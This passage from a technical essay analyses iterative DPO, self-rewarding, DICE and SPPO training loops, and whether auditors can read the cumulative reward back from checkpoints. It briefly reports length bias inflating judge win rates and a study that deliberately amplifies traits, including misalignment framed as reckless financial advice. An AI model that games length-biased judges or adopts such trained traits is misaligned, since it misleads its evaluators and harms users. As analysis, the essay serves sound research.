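An auditor can compute the left side as before, but the right side no longer has the same meaning. The trainer specified a rule for turning a policy into a reward, but nobody set the rewards or their sum in advance. A different starting model, set of prompts or random seed would have changed how the policy developed during training, and so produced a different sum.

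The term "cumulative reward" also becomes ambiguous. With a fixed judge, adding up its scores over T rounds gives the same result as scoring the responses once and multiplying by T. In a self-rewarding loop the judge changes, so the final model's scores may rank responses differently from the accumulated sum. The sum accounts for how the final policy differs from the starting model, but it reflects one particular sequence of judges and doesn't necessarily predict what another round would reward.

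### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built such a loop from Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. Under the judge prompt, an answer earns one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The fine-tuned model, M1, is the starting model π_0.

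In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The current policy generated four responses to each prompt and graded each one three times. The team averaged the grades, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and discarded ties. DPO with β = 0.1 trained M2 on 3,964 pairs graded by M1, then M3 on 6,942 pairs graded by M2. These are the only two rounds of preference training in the published loop.

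| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

These win rates do not correct for GPT-4's preference for long answers, and responses more than doubled in length, so part of the gain may come from length. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) cites weak results in mathematics as a reason to grade individual reasoning steps instead.

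The last row of the table concerns the reward itself. Without the grading examples, the fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, so most of the judge's improvement came before the loop began. The later gains are small, but the reward may still have changed a lot. Two judges with accuracies of 78.7% and 80.4% could disagree on anywhere from 2% to 41% of pairs, depending on how much their errors overlap. The reward also depends on the wording of the judge prompt. When Yuan and colleagues gave the model without grading examples a different five-point prompt, its agreement with humans dropped from 65.1% to 26.6%.

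An auditor with all three checkpoints has an unusual advantage here, because M1 and M2 were the judges as well as the references. The auditor can rerun the published judge prompt on both and compare the grades with β times the per-round log-ratio. Someone with only M3 can also run it as a judge, but no round of training used M3's grades. Even all three checkpoints don't capture the influence of Claude 2, another company's model, which the team used to decide when to stop each round.

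### A theory of why self-rewarding works

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for a simplified loop with no judge prompt. The reward is the policy's own log-probability, r_t = log π_(t−1)(y|x), so responses that are already more likely under the policy receive higher rewards. In each round, the trainer samples n pairs of responses from the current policy and fits the implicit reward gaps to the log-probability gaps by least squares.

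The theory measures the quality of a policy by its confidence. Let y_t* be the most likely response under π_t. The "policy condition number" is

κ_t = E[ 1 / π_t(y_t*|x) ]

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 if the policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, and 1,000 if the top answer to every prompt has a probability of 0.001. Fu and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single round leaves the top answer with a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts that grows with √(κ_0/n). A diffuse starting model therefore needs many samples.

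For T rounds, their main theorem states that, with high probability over the samples,

P[ π_T(y_T*|x) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ (1/(γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

where ≲ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The left side is the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. The constant c is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives to its top answer, on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Both must be positive. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the exact optimum and that β, read as the strength of the penalty, is at most of order 1/√n.

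The starting model appears in the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with T. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor start, but their conclusion is weakened by defining c over all rounds, including round 0. Since the starting model's top answer has a probability of at least c on every prompt, κ_0 can't exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, even at T = 1, and infinitely many rounds can at most halve the bound. A diffuse starting model makes c small, which affects the first term however many rounds are run. Defining c over later rounds only would avoid this, but it would assume much of the confidence that iteration is supposed to create.

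The exact solution, which is easy to derive, shows what the loop does to the answers themselves. Tilting π_(t−1) by its own log-probability raises it to the power 1 + 1/β, so

π_T ∝ π_0^((1 + 1/β)^T)

The cumulative reward is a multiple of log π_0. The following table applies this to the earlier starting probabilities with β = 1.

| Rounds | A | B | C | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
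| 1 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 1.02 |

As the theory predicts, the policy becomes confident, but in the answer the starting model already favoured. If C were the correct answer, the loop would nearly eliminate it. The starting model has less and less effect on how confident the final policy is, but apart from sampling errors, it alone determines which answer the policy favours. Sampling errors could change the top answer, but the theorem gives no reason to think such a change is more likely to be for the better than for the worse.

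Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit an external preference. Sharpening can still help where a model's most likely answer is usually right, and they cite experiments on reasoning tasks in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models. Sharpening is a weaker explanation of Yuan and colleagues' results, which came from written grades. Yuan and colleagues' two rounds also added 5.4 and 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, which does not fit the pattern Fu and colleagues point to, of early gains followed by a plateau.

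### Grading with the implicit reward

A model that has been through DPO already contains a reward, so it can score responses without a judge prompt. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* builds a loop on this idea, called DICE. Count the initial, ordinary DPO training as round 1. From round 2 on, DICE samples 16 responses per prompt from π_(t−1) and gives each the score

β · ( log π_(t−1)(y|x) − log π_(t−2)(y|x) ) − α·|y|

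where |y| is the length of the response in characters. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, and DPO trains on these pairs with π_(t−1) as the reference.

Without the length penalty, the winners in the first generated dataset were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. DICE searches for the α that brings this gap closest to zero, and α = 0.023 reduced it to −21. DICE also replays comparisons from the first round of DPO, which the paper treats as human preferences. They made up half of each dataset for Zephyr, a model based on Mistral 7B, and a tenth for a model based on Llama 3 8B.

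The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Prompted judge" is a version of Yuan and colleagues' method in which the model grades responses without special training. In the last row, DPO continues on the original comparisons, and the reference moves after each round.

| Training | Zephyr: start | +1 round | +2 | +3 | Llama 3: start | +1 round | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
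| DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Prompted judge | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| Original data, new reference | 12.69 | 13.40 | 4.58 | – | 18.20 | 22.29 | 22.50 | – |

The headline gains of 8.02 and 9.35 points come after two DICE rounds. On Llama 3, nearly half of the gain also appears in the last row, so DICE itself contributed closer to five points. The team tuned β and the share of replayed data on AlpacaEval 2, but the best share there was also the best, or tied for best, on Arena-Hard.

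These gains depended on a length penalty and replayed data as well as the implicit reward. With neither, one round raised Zephyr's score only from 12.69 to 13.32. Adding the penalty raised the score to 18.88. Replay added almost nothing in the first DICE round, but without it the second round brought no further improvement.

### Linear growth and doubling

We can derive what such a loop would accumulate if every round were exact. This derivation is not from a published paper, and it leaves out the length penalty and the replayed data. It assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the implicit reward as the reward. DPO's optimum then reproduces the scores, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

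Suppose first that round t scores responses with the last per-round log-ratio, as DICE does. The scores are β·Δ_(t−1), and training to the optimum makes β·Δ_t equal to them, so every round repeats the first:

Δ_t = Δ_(t−1) = … = Δ_1, and therefore log π_T − log π_0 = T·Δ_1

Now suppose that the trainer scores responses with the log-ratio to the starting model instead. Write L_t for log π_t − log π_0. The scores are β·L_(t−1), the round adds L_(t−1) to the log-ratio, and so

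L_t = 2·L_(t−1), and therefore L_T = 2^(T−1)·Δ_1

The total doubles every round. The table shows the consequences at β = 0.1.

| Rounds, including the first | First reward counted (last log-ratio) | Effective β | First reward counted (log-ratio to start) | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.050 | 2 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.033 | 4 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.025 | 8 | 0.013 |
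| 6 | 6 | 0.017 | 32 | 0.003 |

The two rules give identical results in the first self-scored round and then diverge quickly. By the sixth round, doubling has pushed the effective β below 0.005, the value at which Liu and colleagues' models did badly. Under either rule, the loop adds no new information about preferences. It applies the first round's reward with an ever weaker penalty, so the cumulative reward is ambiguous only in its scale.

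This changes if each round adds an error to the reward it learns, because that error becomes part of the reward for the next round. After T rounds of the linear rule, the total contains the first round's error T times, the second round's T − 1 times, and so on. For independent errors of equal size, the ratio of the original reward to the accumulated error falls to 67% of its first-round value after five rounds and 51% after ten. Under the doubling rule, it levels off at about 87%, because the scores soon become much larger than any new error. The doubling rule therefore preserves the original ranking better, but it exaggerates the differences in score far more.

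Replaying original comparisons limits the drift. Suppose a fraction γ of the comparisons follows the original reward, and reward gaps are small enough that the mixed labels act like an average of the original reward and the model's own. An inherited error is then multiplied by 1 − γ in each round. With half the data replayed, the error halves every round, which fits the finding that replay mattered in Zephyr's second DICE round but not its first.

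#### Best-versus-worst labels

Actual DICE rounds depart from both rules because the response with the highest score always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins every time must have an infinitely higher reward, so no finite log-ratio minimises the loss on such pairs. The size of each round's update depends on when training stops, here after 300 steps, and not on the score gap, since a pair separated by 0.1 gets the same label as one separated by 10.

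This labelling also removes the difference between the two scoring rules. In the exact case, L_(t−1) is a positive multiple of Δ_(t−1), so both rules rank the 16 candidates identically and choose the same best and worst. The optimiser then determines whether the log-ratio to the starting model grows linearly, doubles or does neither.

The length penalty also changes the accumulated reward. If the rounds were exact, β·Δ_2 would equal r_1 − α_2·|y|, and round 3 would start from that penalized reward before applying its own penalty. Since that reward should already be nearly length-neutral, the search for α_3 should return a value near zero.

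DICE's third round erased most of the gains. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have caused the drop. An effective penalty that was too weak, or accumulated errors in the reward, could also explain it, and the published win rates can't separate these explanations. The log-ratios from each round could help. If they only grew and the ranking of responses stayed the same, the weak penalty would be the more likely cause. If the ranking changed, accumulated errors would be more likely.

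### Self-play against earlier policies

In self-play methods, the reward in each round depends on the current policy because that policy is the opponent. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) reports that the first round of its method, SPIN, performed about as well as DPO trained on 62,000 new examples, and that the second did better on most of the test datasets. SPIN is the simplest case for the accumulated total. If the policy converges to π*, the distribution of the human answers, the scaled log-ratios must add up to β·log(π*/π_0) whichever path it took, even though each round's reward depends on that path.

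SPPO (self-play preference optimization) has no such fixed target. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, designed it for judges whose preferences no single reward can reproduce. Let P(y ≻ π) be the probability that the judge prefers y to a response drawn from π. Each round applies the multiplicative-weights update, a standard method for learning to play games:

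π_t(y|x) ∝ π_(t−1)(y|x) · exp( P(y ≻ π_(t−1)) / β )

This is a tilt by the win rate against the previous policy, so the cumulative reward is the sum of y's win rates against π_0, π_1, …, π_(T−1). The sum equals T times y's win rate against a response sampled from one of these policies, chosen uniformly at random.

#### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose the judge always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward can fit these preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The win rates are still defined in every round, and so is their sum. The table shows exact SPPO rounds at β = 0.5 from the usual starting probabilities. The last three columns give the sum of the win rates minus T/2, so zero means an average win rate of 1/2.

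| Rounds | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −0.04 | −0.40 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.19 | −0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.79 |

The judge never changes, yet the cumulative reward ranks C first after three and six rounds and B first after nine and twelve. An auditor who compares π_0 with π_12 correctly recovers the totals in the last row. But if the auditor reads those totals as the judge's preferences, they give the order B, A, C, which contradicts two of the judge's three preferences. Stopping after nine rounds would give B, C, A, which contradicts one.

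Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies converges to a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. Their proof doesn't cover the last policy. The average converges at a rate of 1/√T if 1/β shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In this game the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. The twelve policies that served as opponents average (0.25, 0.39, 0.36), while the latest policy, which is the one trainers normally release, keeps circling.

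#### SPPO in practice

Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of training, each on a different third of 60,000 prompts. The judge was PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares responses directly, so its rankings need not be consistent. The length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1 for the starting model, Mistral 7B Instruct, to 24.8, 26.9 and 28.5 after successive rounds. Their own iterative DPO runs with the same judge scored 23.8, 24.2 and 22.3.

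This advantage is not evidence that cyclic preferences matter. Wu and colleagues do not measure how often PairRM's preferences form cycles, and they credit the advantage to SPPO's loss, which sets a separate target for each response's log-ratio instead of only widening the gap between the two. Both methods trained on the best and worst of five responses. *S-SPPO* (2026) faults SPPO's targets for ignoring how similar the two responses are in meaning, and adjusts them to account for that similarity.

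The sum of win rates also describes these runs only loosely. They used 1/β = 1,000, so a response that wins 90% of the time has a target log-ratio of 400. No probability can exceed 1, so a response can reach that target only if its starting probability was below e^(−400). Many rounds must therefore have ended far from the exact update.

Direct Nash Optimization, another 2024 method, has a similar gap between theory and practice. According to Wu and colleagues, its theory fits differences in win rates, which cancels the prompt-only term, but in practice it runs iterative DPO on pairs that GPT-4 scored numerically. If the scorer stays fixed, exact rounds accumulate ordinary rewards.

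*RSPO* (2025) raises the separate concern that, after several rounds, SPPO's policy can move far from the starting model, into regions where a small judge like PairRM is unreliable. RSPO adds a penalty for departing from the starting model. This penalty makes older win rates count for less and less in the total, as in the two-anchor update described earlier.

#### Recovering the preferences themselves

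For exact SPPO rounds, the sequence of policies contains more than it does in ordinary iterative DPO. (This derivation, too, is not from a published paper.) A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the average of P(y ≻ π_(t−1)) over responses drawn from π_(t−1) is ½. Averaging the log of the update over those responses gives

log Z_t(x) = 1/(2β) + KL(π_(t−1) ‖ π_t)

Sampling from π_(t−1) and averaging the log-ratios therefore gives an estimate of the prompt-only term, which is normally lost. The formula also shows the error in SPPO's loss, which omits the KL term by replacing log Z_t with 1/(2β).

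If the prompt-only term is known, each round gives every response's win rate against a known mixture of opponents. Each win rate is a linear equation in the judge's pairwise preferences, so for n possible responses, n − 1 rounds with linearly independent policies determine all the preferences, including cycles. For example, two rounds are enough for rock, paper, scissors. A language model has far too many possible responses for three rounds to determine all the preferences, but each saved policy still adds equations that the first and last models alone don't provide.

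## What if a round stops before its optimum?

The formulas so far assume that every round reaches its optimum. Real rounds run for a limited number of steps on a finite dataset, and the network can't represent every policy. The per-round log-ratios still add up to the final log-ratio. The implicit reward also still fits the policy perfectly, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves in general.

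A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that training worked as intended. Write e_t for the difference between the implicit reward and the specified one:

β_t · Δ_t(y|x) = r_t(x,y) + e_t(x,y) + a prompt-only term

The error e_t is zero if round t reaches its optimum. Otherwise, an auditor who has only the models can recover the sum of r_t and e_t, but not either term separately. With a constant β, β times the final log-ratio equals the cumulative reward plus the sum of the errors. This total is the reward that would have turned the starting model into the final one in a single ideal round, and it need not match anything a trainer specified. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues note that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward, but that reward may not be well behaved.

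### Stopping early

The mildest error comes from a round that moves in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose that each response has its own adjustable score, the reward gaps are small, and the dataset compares every pair of responses equally often. Gradient descent on the DPO loss then closes all the gaps at the same relative rate. If training stops after a fraction s of the way, the implicit reward is s·r_t, so the ranking is right and every gap is too small by the same factor. (This derivation and the worked examples below do not come from published papers.)

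A round that stops at fraction s produces the same policy as a complete round at β/s. A run with a constant nominal β can therefore behave like one in which β changed, and then the final log-ratio doesn't give the cumulative reward. For example, suppose that B's reward is 1 above A's in round 1 and 0.7 below it in round 2, a total of +0.3. If round 1 stops at 50% and round 2 at 90%, the implicit reward differences add up to 0.50 − 0.63 = −0.13, which ranks A above B. Having the intermediate policies doesn't fix this, because the auditor doesn't know the fractions.

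Early stopping can also get the ranking within a round wrong. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and 90% of the comparisons are between A and B, with the other 10% between B and C. At first, B's score rises eight times as fast as C's, so the implicit reward ranks B first. C overtakes B only once the gap between A and B has reached about 93% of its final size. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues, uneven comparisons did lasting harm because the model had too few parameters to express the reward. Here the model can express it, and the harm depends only on when training stops.

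### Labels with no finite optimum

Some rounds have no optimum, as with DICE's best-versus-worst labels. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, which guarantees a finite optimal reward. Ordinary datasets often violate this assumption too, because they record only one choice for each pair. Then only the network's tendency to treat similar pairs alike can keep the fitted gap finite.

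The growth of the gap is easy to work out for one pair with one label. The implicit reward gap m grows at a rate of k·σ(−m), where k depends on the learning rate, β and the network. Starting from m = 0, the solution after training time t satisfies

m + e^m = k·t + 1

so m is roughly log(k·t) once training is well under way. At k·t = 10, 100 and 1,000 the gap is 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Training ten times as long adds about 2.3, and a pair that the trainer shows twice as often ends up with a gap about 0.7 larger. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, cite earlier work by Fisch and colleagues in which implicit rewards tended towards infinity and even preferred responses often ended with probabilities near zero.

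### Responses outside the comparisons

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that DPO learns only from the chosen and rejected labels in its dataset and has no reward model to score other responses. Its loss therefore doesn't constrain the probabilities of those responses. Suppose the starting probabilities are the usual 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, β = 1, and the data compare only A and B, with B's reward higher by 1. The loss is lowest whenever B is 1.63 times as likely as A. Both of the following policies satisfy this.

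| | A | B | C | C's implicit reward relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | – |
| First solution | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 | −0.50 |
| Second solution | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.900 | +3.08 |

Which solution training reaches depends on the optimiser and on how the network generalises. The second solution is an example of the overoptimisation that TR-DPO is meant to prevent, with probability moving from both compared responses to an unseen one. Rafailov and colleagues link the decline of implicit rewards during training to the choice of reference. An auditor who scores only the responses in the dataset would find both log-ratios negative. The ratio π/π_ref always averages 1 over responses sampled from the reference, so the policy must have raised the probability of a response that the auditor did not score. Sampling from the trained policy would immediately reveal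 that response, C.

More passes over the same data can't supply the missing comparisons. Shu and colleagues derive the exact shortfall for a related method, supervised training on stored responses weighted by a function of the reward. If the optimal policy gives the stored responses a total probability of P, the best policy confined to them falls short of the penalised optimum by β·log(1/P). At P = 10% the shortfall is 2.3β, however many epochs the trainer runs. The formula doesn't apply to DPO, whose policy isn't confined to its dataset, but DPO also needs new responses.

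### When are DPO and RLHF equivalent?

Yang and colleagues look for the source of DPO's failures in its derivation. Write δ for the policy's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and δ_ref for the same quantity under the reference. The optimum of the penalised objective has

δ* = δ_ref + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β

If the reference favours the rejected response strongly enough, δ* is still negative, and the optimal policy is more likely to produce the response that people like less. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation assumes δ* > 0 on every pair, and their theorem makes the equivalence of DPO and RLHF conditional on it. They call the policies with δ above δ_ref but below zero the "undesirable solution space". These policies have a lower DPO loss than the reference but still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

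Their condition correctly identifies when the optimum favours the wrong response, but it applies to RLHF as well as DPO. The derivation requires only that δ* − δ_ref equal the reward gap divided by β, which is true whatever the sign of δ*. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response 10% of the probability and the rejected one 90%, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1. Exact RLHF raises the preferred response to 23%, and so does exact DPO with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Yang and colleagues note that RLHF can end with such a policy and describe it as the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. The implicit reward gap is also correct, at exactly 1, even though the policy still prefers the rejected response.

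The concern about training is better founded, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the policy improves on its reference. In the sDPO experiments, the starting model had an average δ of −38.6 on the second dataset. At β = 0.1, the gradient factor σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)) for a policy starting there would fall from 0.5 to 0.02 by the time the policy gave the two responses equal probability, so a short run could easily stop before then.

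If the reference moves after each round, rounds that reach their optimum with the same reward raise the preferred response in the 10% and 90% example to 23%, 45% and then 69%. The third round gets the order right, but by then the reward has been applied three times. Yang and colleagues instead add constraints that push the policy to prefer the chosen response, and report better benchmark results than existing methods. An auditor who inverted such a round with the standard formula would mistake the effect of the constraints for reward.

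### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Approximate rounds can still produce a good policy. The most complete theory of this comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, who study reinforcement learning with a known numerical reward. They measure a policy by its response coverage,

C_π = E[ 1 / π(best responses to x | x) ]

averaged over prompts. For one prompt, this is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, so smaller is better. A starting model that gives the best response a probability of 0.2 has a coverage of 5.

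Their first result concerns REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that changes the weights in the direction that raises average reward fastest. REINFORCE can make the best response rarer even as the average reward rises. Suppose the best response has probability 0.2 and reward 1, a second has probability 0.6 and reward 0.9, and many poor responses with reward 0 share the rest. The average reward is 0.74. If every response has its own score, a step changes each score in proportion to the response's probability times its reward minus the average, which is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the second. The second response's score rises so much more that, after renormalising, the best response loses probability.

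Huang and colleagues prove that this "coverage collapse" can become extreme. For any ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a starting coverage of at most 6. Coverage rises to a value exponential in 1/√ε on the way to a policy within ε of the best possible reward, and the number of steps grows with coverage. This happens with exact gradients, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses causes it.

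A penalty for departing from the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. To get within ε of the best reward, β has to be of order ε, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after it has collapsed. At a learning rate of 0.2, the constants in the proof guarantee a minimum of about 680 steps for ε = 0.001 and more than 50 billion for ε = 0.0001. This is a worst case, and it is severe only when the trainer requires a nearly perfect policy.

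#### The reset algorithm

The proposed remedy is a template called Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. In each round, the trainer resets the reference to the current policy π_t, then runs an inner training loop to get close to a target, which is π_t tilted by r/β. The penalty can stay strong because each round needs only a local improvement. If every round reached its target exactly, the policies would follow the repeated tilt described earlier, and the average reward after T rounds would be within β·log(C_base)/T of the best possible, where C_base is the starting model's coverage.

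The central theorem allows for errors. It requires every round to satisfy

KL(π_(t+1) ‖ target_t) ≤ 1 / ( 64 · C_base · T² · log(eT) )

The final policy then falls short of the best reward by at most β·log(2·C_base)/T, almost the same bound as in the exact case. On most prompts, every policy in the run produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. The table gives the guarantee for C_base = 6.

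| Rounds | KL allowed per round | Largest reward shortfall | Prompts that keep half their coverage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.83β | 65% |
| 10 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25β | 72% |
| 100 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.025β | 79% |

The theorem applies to any sequence of policies that meets the tolerance and gives every response some probability, but it assumes the same reward and the same β in every round. To show that a training algorithm meets the tolerance, Huang and colleagues in most cases also assume that the policies are softmax-linear and that the reward is linear in the same features. They then bound the number of samples and gradient steps needed by simplified versions of several algorithms in current use, including PPO and the method used to train the Kimi models.

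Rebel-OnPolicy is the closest of these to iterative DPO. It samples two responses from the current policy and fits the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards. They don't prove the case of DPO's loss on preference labels, but they argue that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse because it has the same optimum as the penalised objective. That is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem tracks the steps of REINFORCE, and training on a different loss with the same optimum can take a different path to it.

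Huang and colleagues note that inner loops commonly take one to four gradient steps in practice, but their analysis requires each round to be solved well enough that errors don't compound. Their simulation resets the reference every 100 steps and uses exact gradients on a small constructed problem, not a language model.

### Small KL errors can be large log-ratio errors

The theorem guarantees performance, but not that an auditor can read the reward. Suppose a round's target gives some response a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the trained policy gives it 10⁻⁹, with the other probabilities scaled up to compensate. The policy's KL divergence from the target is about 10⁻⁶, well within the tolerance for ten rounds, but the log-ratio for that response is off by log 1,000, or 6.9. At β = 1, the auditor would conclude that the trainer had penalised the response heavily, when the trainer might have been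 neutral about it.

The divergence is so small because KL averages the log-ratio over responses drawn from the trained policy, which almost never produces this one. The divergence is larger when the policy overstates a rare response's probability. If the target probability is 10⁻⁹ and the policy gives 10⁻⁶, the divergence is about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is still within the tolerance.

The same calculation gives the maximum error in the log-ratio of a whole group of responses, such as all refusals. The table uses a single prompt and the ten-round tolerance of 7.9 × 10⁻⁶.

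| Group's probability under the target | Largest understatement of its log-ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.46 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 |
| Below 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | No limit |

The reward can still be read back for common kinds of behaviour, but not for individual long responses. A 200-token answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 60% has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the tolerance puts no useful limit on its log-ratio. The divergence in the theorem is also an average over prompts, so errors on a few prompts can be much larger than the limits in the table.

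Huang and colleagues' second criterion is closer to what an auditor wants. They centre the specified reward and β times the per-round log-ratio, subtract the first from the second for each response, and average the squared difference over responses from π_t. With C_base = 6, ten rounds, β = 1 and no single error above 1, the mean squared error may be at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A typical response then has an error of about 0.01, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴ could still have an error of 1.

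Shu and colleagues also bound the reward lost to approximate rounds, with an error term that accumulates over rounds. The term is a difference of two KL divergences, which equals the average log-ratio between the exact policy and the trained one, over responses from a comparison policy. Responses that are too likely under the trained policy can offset those that are too unlikely, so a small average is weak evidence that the trained policy is accurate on any one response.

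### How errors combine over rounds

When the reference moves, errors from one round carry over into the next, even if the next round is solved exactly. Each round's target is the previous policy tilted by the new reward, so if round 1 leaves a response a thousand times too rare, later exact rounds leave it a thousand times too rare as well. Similarly, if a round applies only 60% of its tilt, the next round does not add the missing 40%. With a fixed reference, further training has the same target and can remove earlier errors. Resetting the reference makes each round easier to solve, but that round's errors then persist unless a later error happens to cancel them.

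How much the errors distort the total reward depends on whether they repeat from round to round. If every round has the same reward and independent errors of equal size, then over T rounds the total reward grows in proportion to T and the typical total error in proportion to √T, so the relative error after ten rounds is about a third of what it is after one. If each round makes the same mistake, for example because the network always raises the probability of long answers too much, the total error also grows in proportion to T, and more rounds don't reduce the relative error.

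Errors from different rounds can also cancel. Round 1 might push a response's log-probability 6.9 too low, and round 2 might restore it after sampling similar responses that the judge liked. The final log-ratio is then right even though the reading from each round is wrong. If β changed between the rounds, the sum of the readings scaled by β is wrong too. With β = 0.1 in round 1 and 0.5 in round 2, the errors are −0.69 and +3.45 in reward units, for a total error of +2.76.

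Huang and colleagues track accumulated error using the square roots of probabilities. The square root of the total probability of the best responses can fall by at most the sum of the square roots of the rounds' KL errors. A drop in probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ lowers its square root by only about 0.001. Log-probabilities have no similar bound, because a KL error of 10⁻⁶ can correspond to an arbitrarily large change in a rare response's log-probability.

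### What checkpoints can diagnose

Checkpoints saved within a round can show whether the policy was still changing when the round stopped. At a constant learning rate, a gap of 0.50, then 0.75, then 0.875 after equal stretches of training appears to be approaching 1. A gap that grows by 2.3 whenever the training time increases tenfold has no limit and suggests labels without noise. The auditor needs the learning-rate schedule to tell these patterns apart from a run that slowed because its learning rate fell to zero. Shu and colleagues note that a small gradient shows that training has become stationary, not that the policy is close to the target.

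Checkpoints from the ends of rounds give less evidence of early stopping. If one reward drove the whole run and each round stopped at its own uniform fraction, the centred log-ratios are multiples of one another, as they would be if β had changed. Access to the original judge can distinguish these cases if its choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, but not if it always makes the same choice for a given pair. In a complete round, the judge should pick the higher-scoring response 62% of the time when the implicit reward gap is 0.5. If it picks that response 73% of the time, the true gap is 1 and the round stopped halfway.

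The sequence of checkpoints can show when something unusual happened to a rare response. If the response's β-scaled log-ratio relative to a common response is 1 in every round except the third, where it is −5.9, the drop came from either a penalty or an error in round 3. The policies are the same in both cases, so the auditor has to score the response with round 3's judge or check that round's labels to find out which it was.

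## Do real training runs accumulate across rounds?

If every round reached its optimum with the same reward, any behaviour that the reward favours would grow stronger each time the reference moved. Multi-round experiments usually report benchmark scores or a judge's ratings instead of log-ratios, so they test this prediction only indirectly. Growth over rounds can also come from a reward that changes between rounds, or from an error carried into later rounds.

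### Models trained to prefer their own outputs

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, come closest to a direct test. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave a model a trait, then trained each new model on text from the one before. The traits included "lucky" (superstitious optimism), "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), misanthropy and misalignment, which here meant reckless financial advice. GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to 12 prompts per trait, scoring both the trait and coherence out of 100.

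The DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the first cycle, the model trained on 100 pairs in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one came from the initial model. In later cycles, the previous cycle's model wrote the chosen responses and the initial model wrote the rejected ones, as if users always preferred the newest model. The team varied β from 0.025 to 0.4 and the number of pairs per cycle from 40 to 160. Each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model in one arm and restarted from the initial model in the other. In both arms, the model each cycle started from was also the reference.

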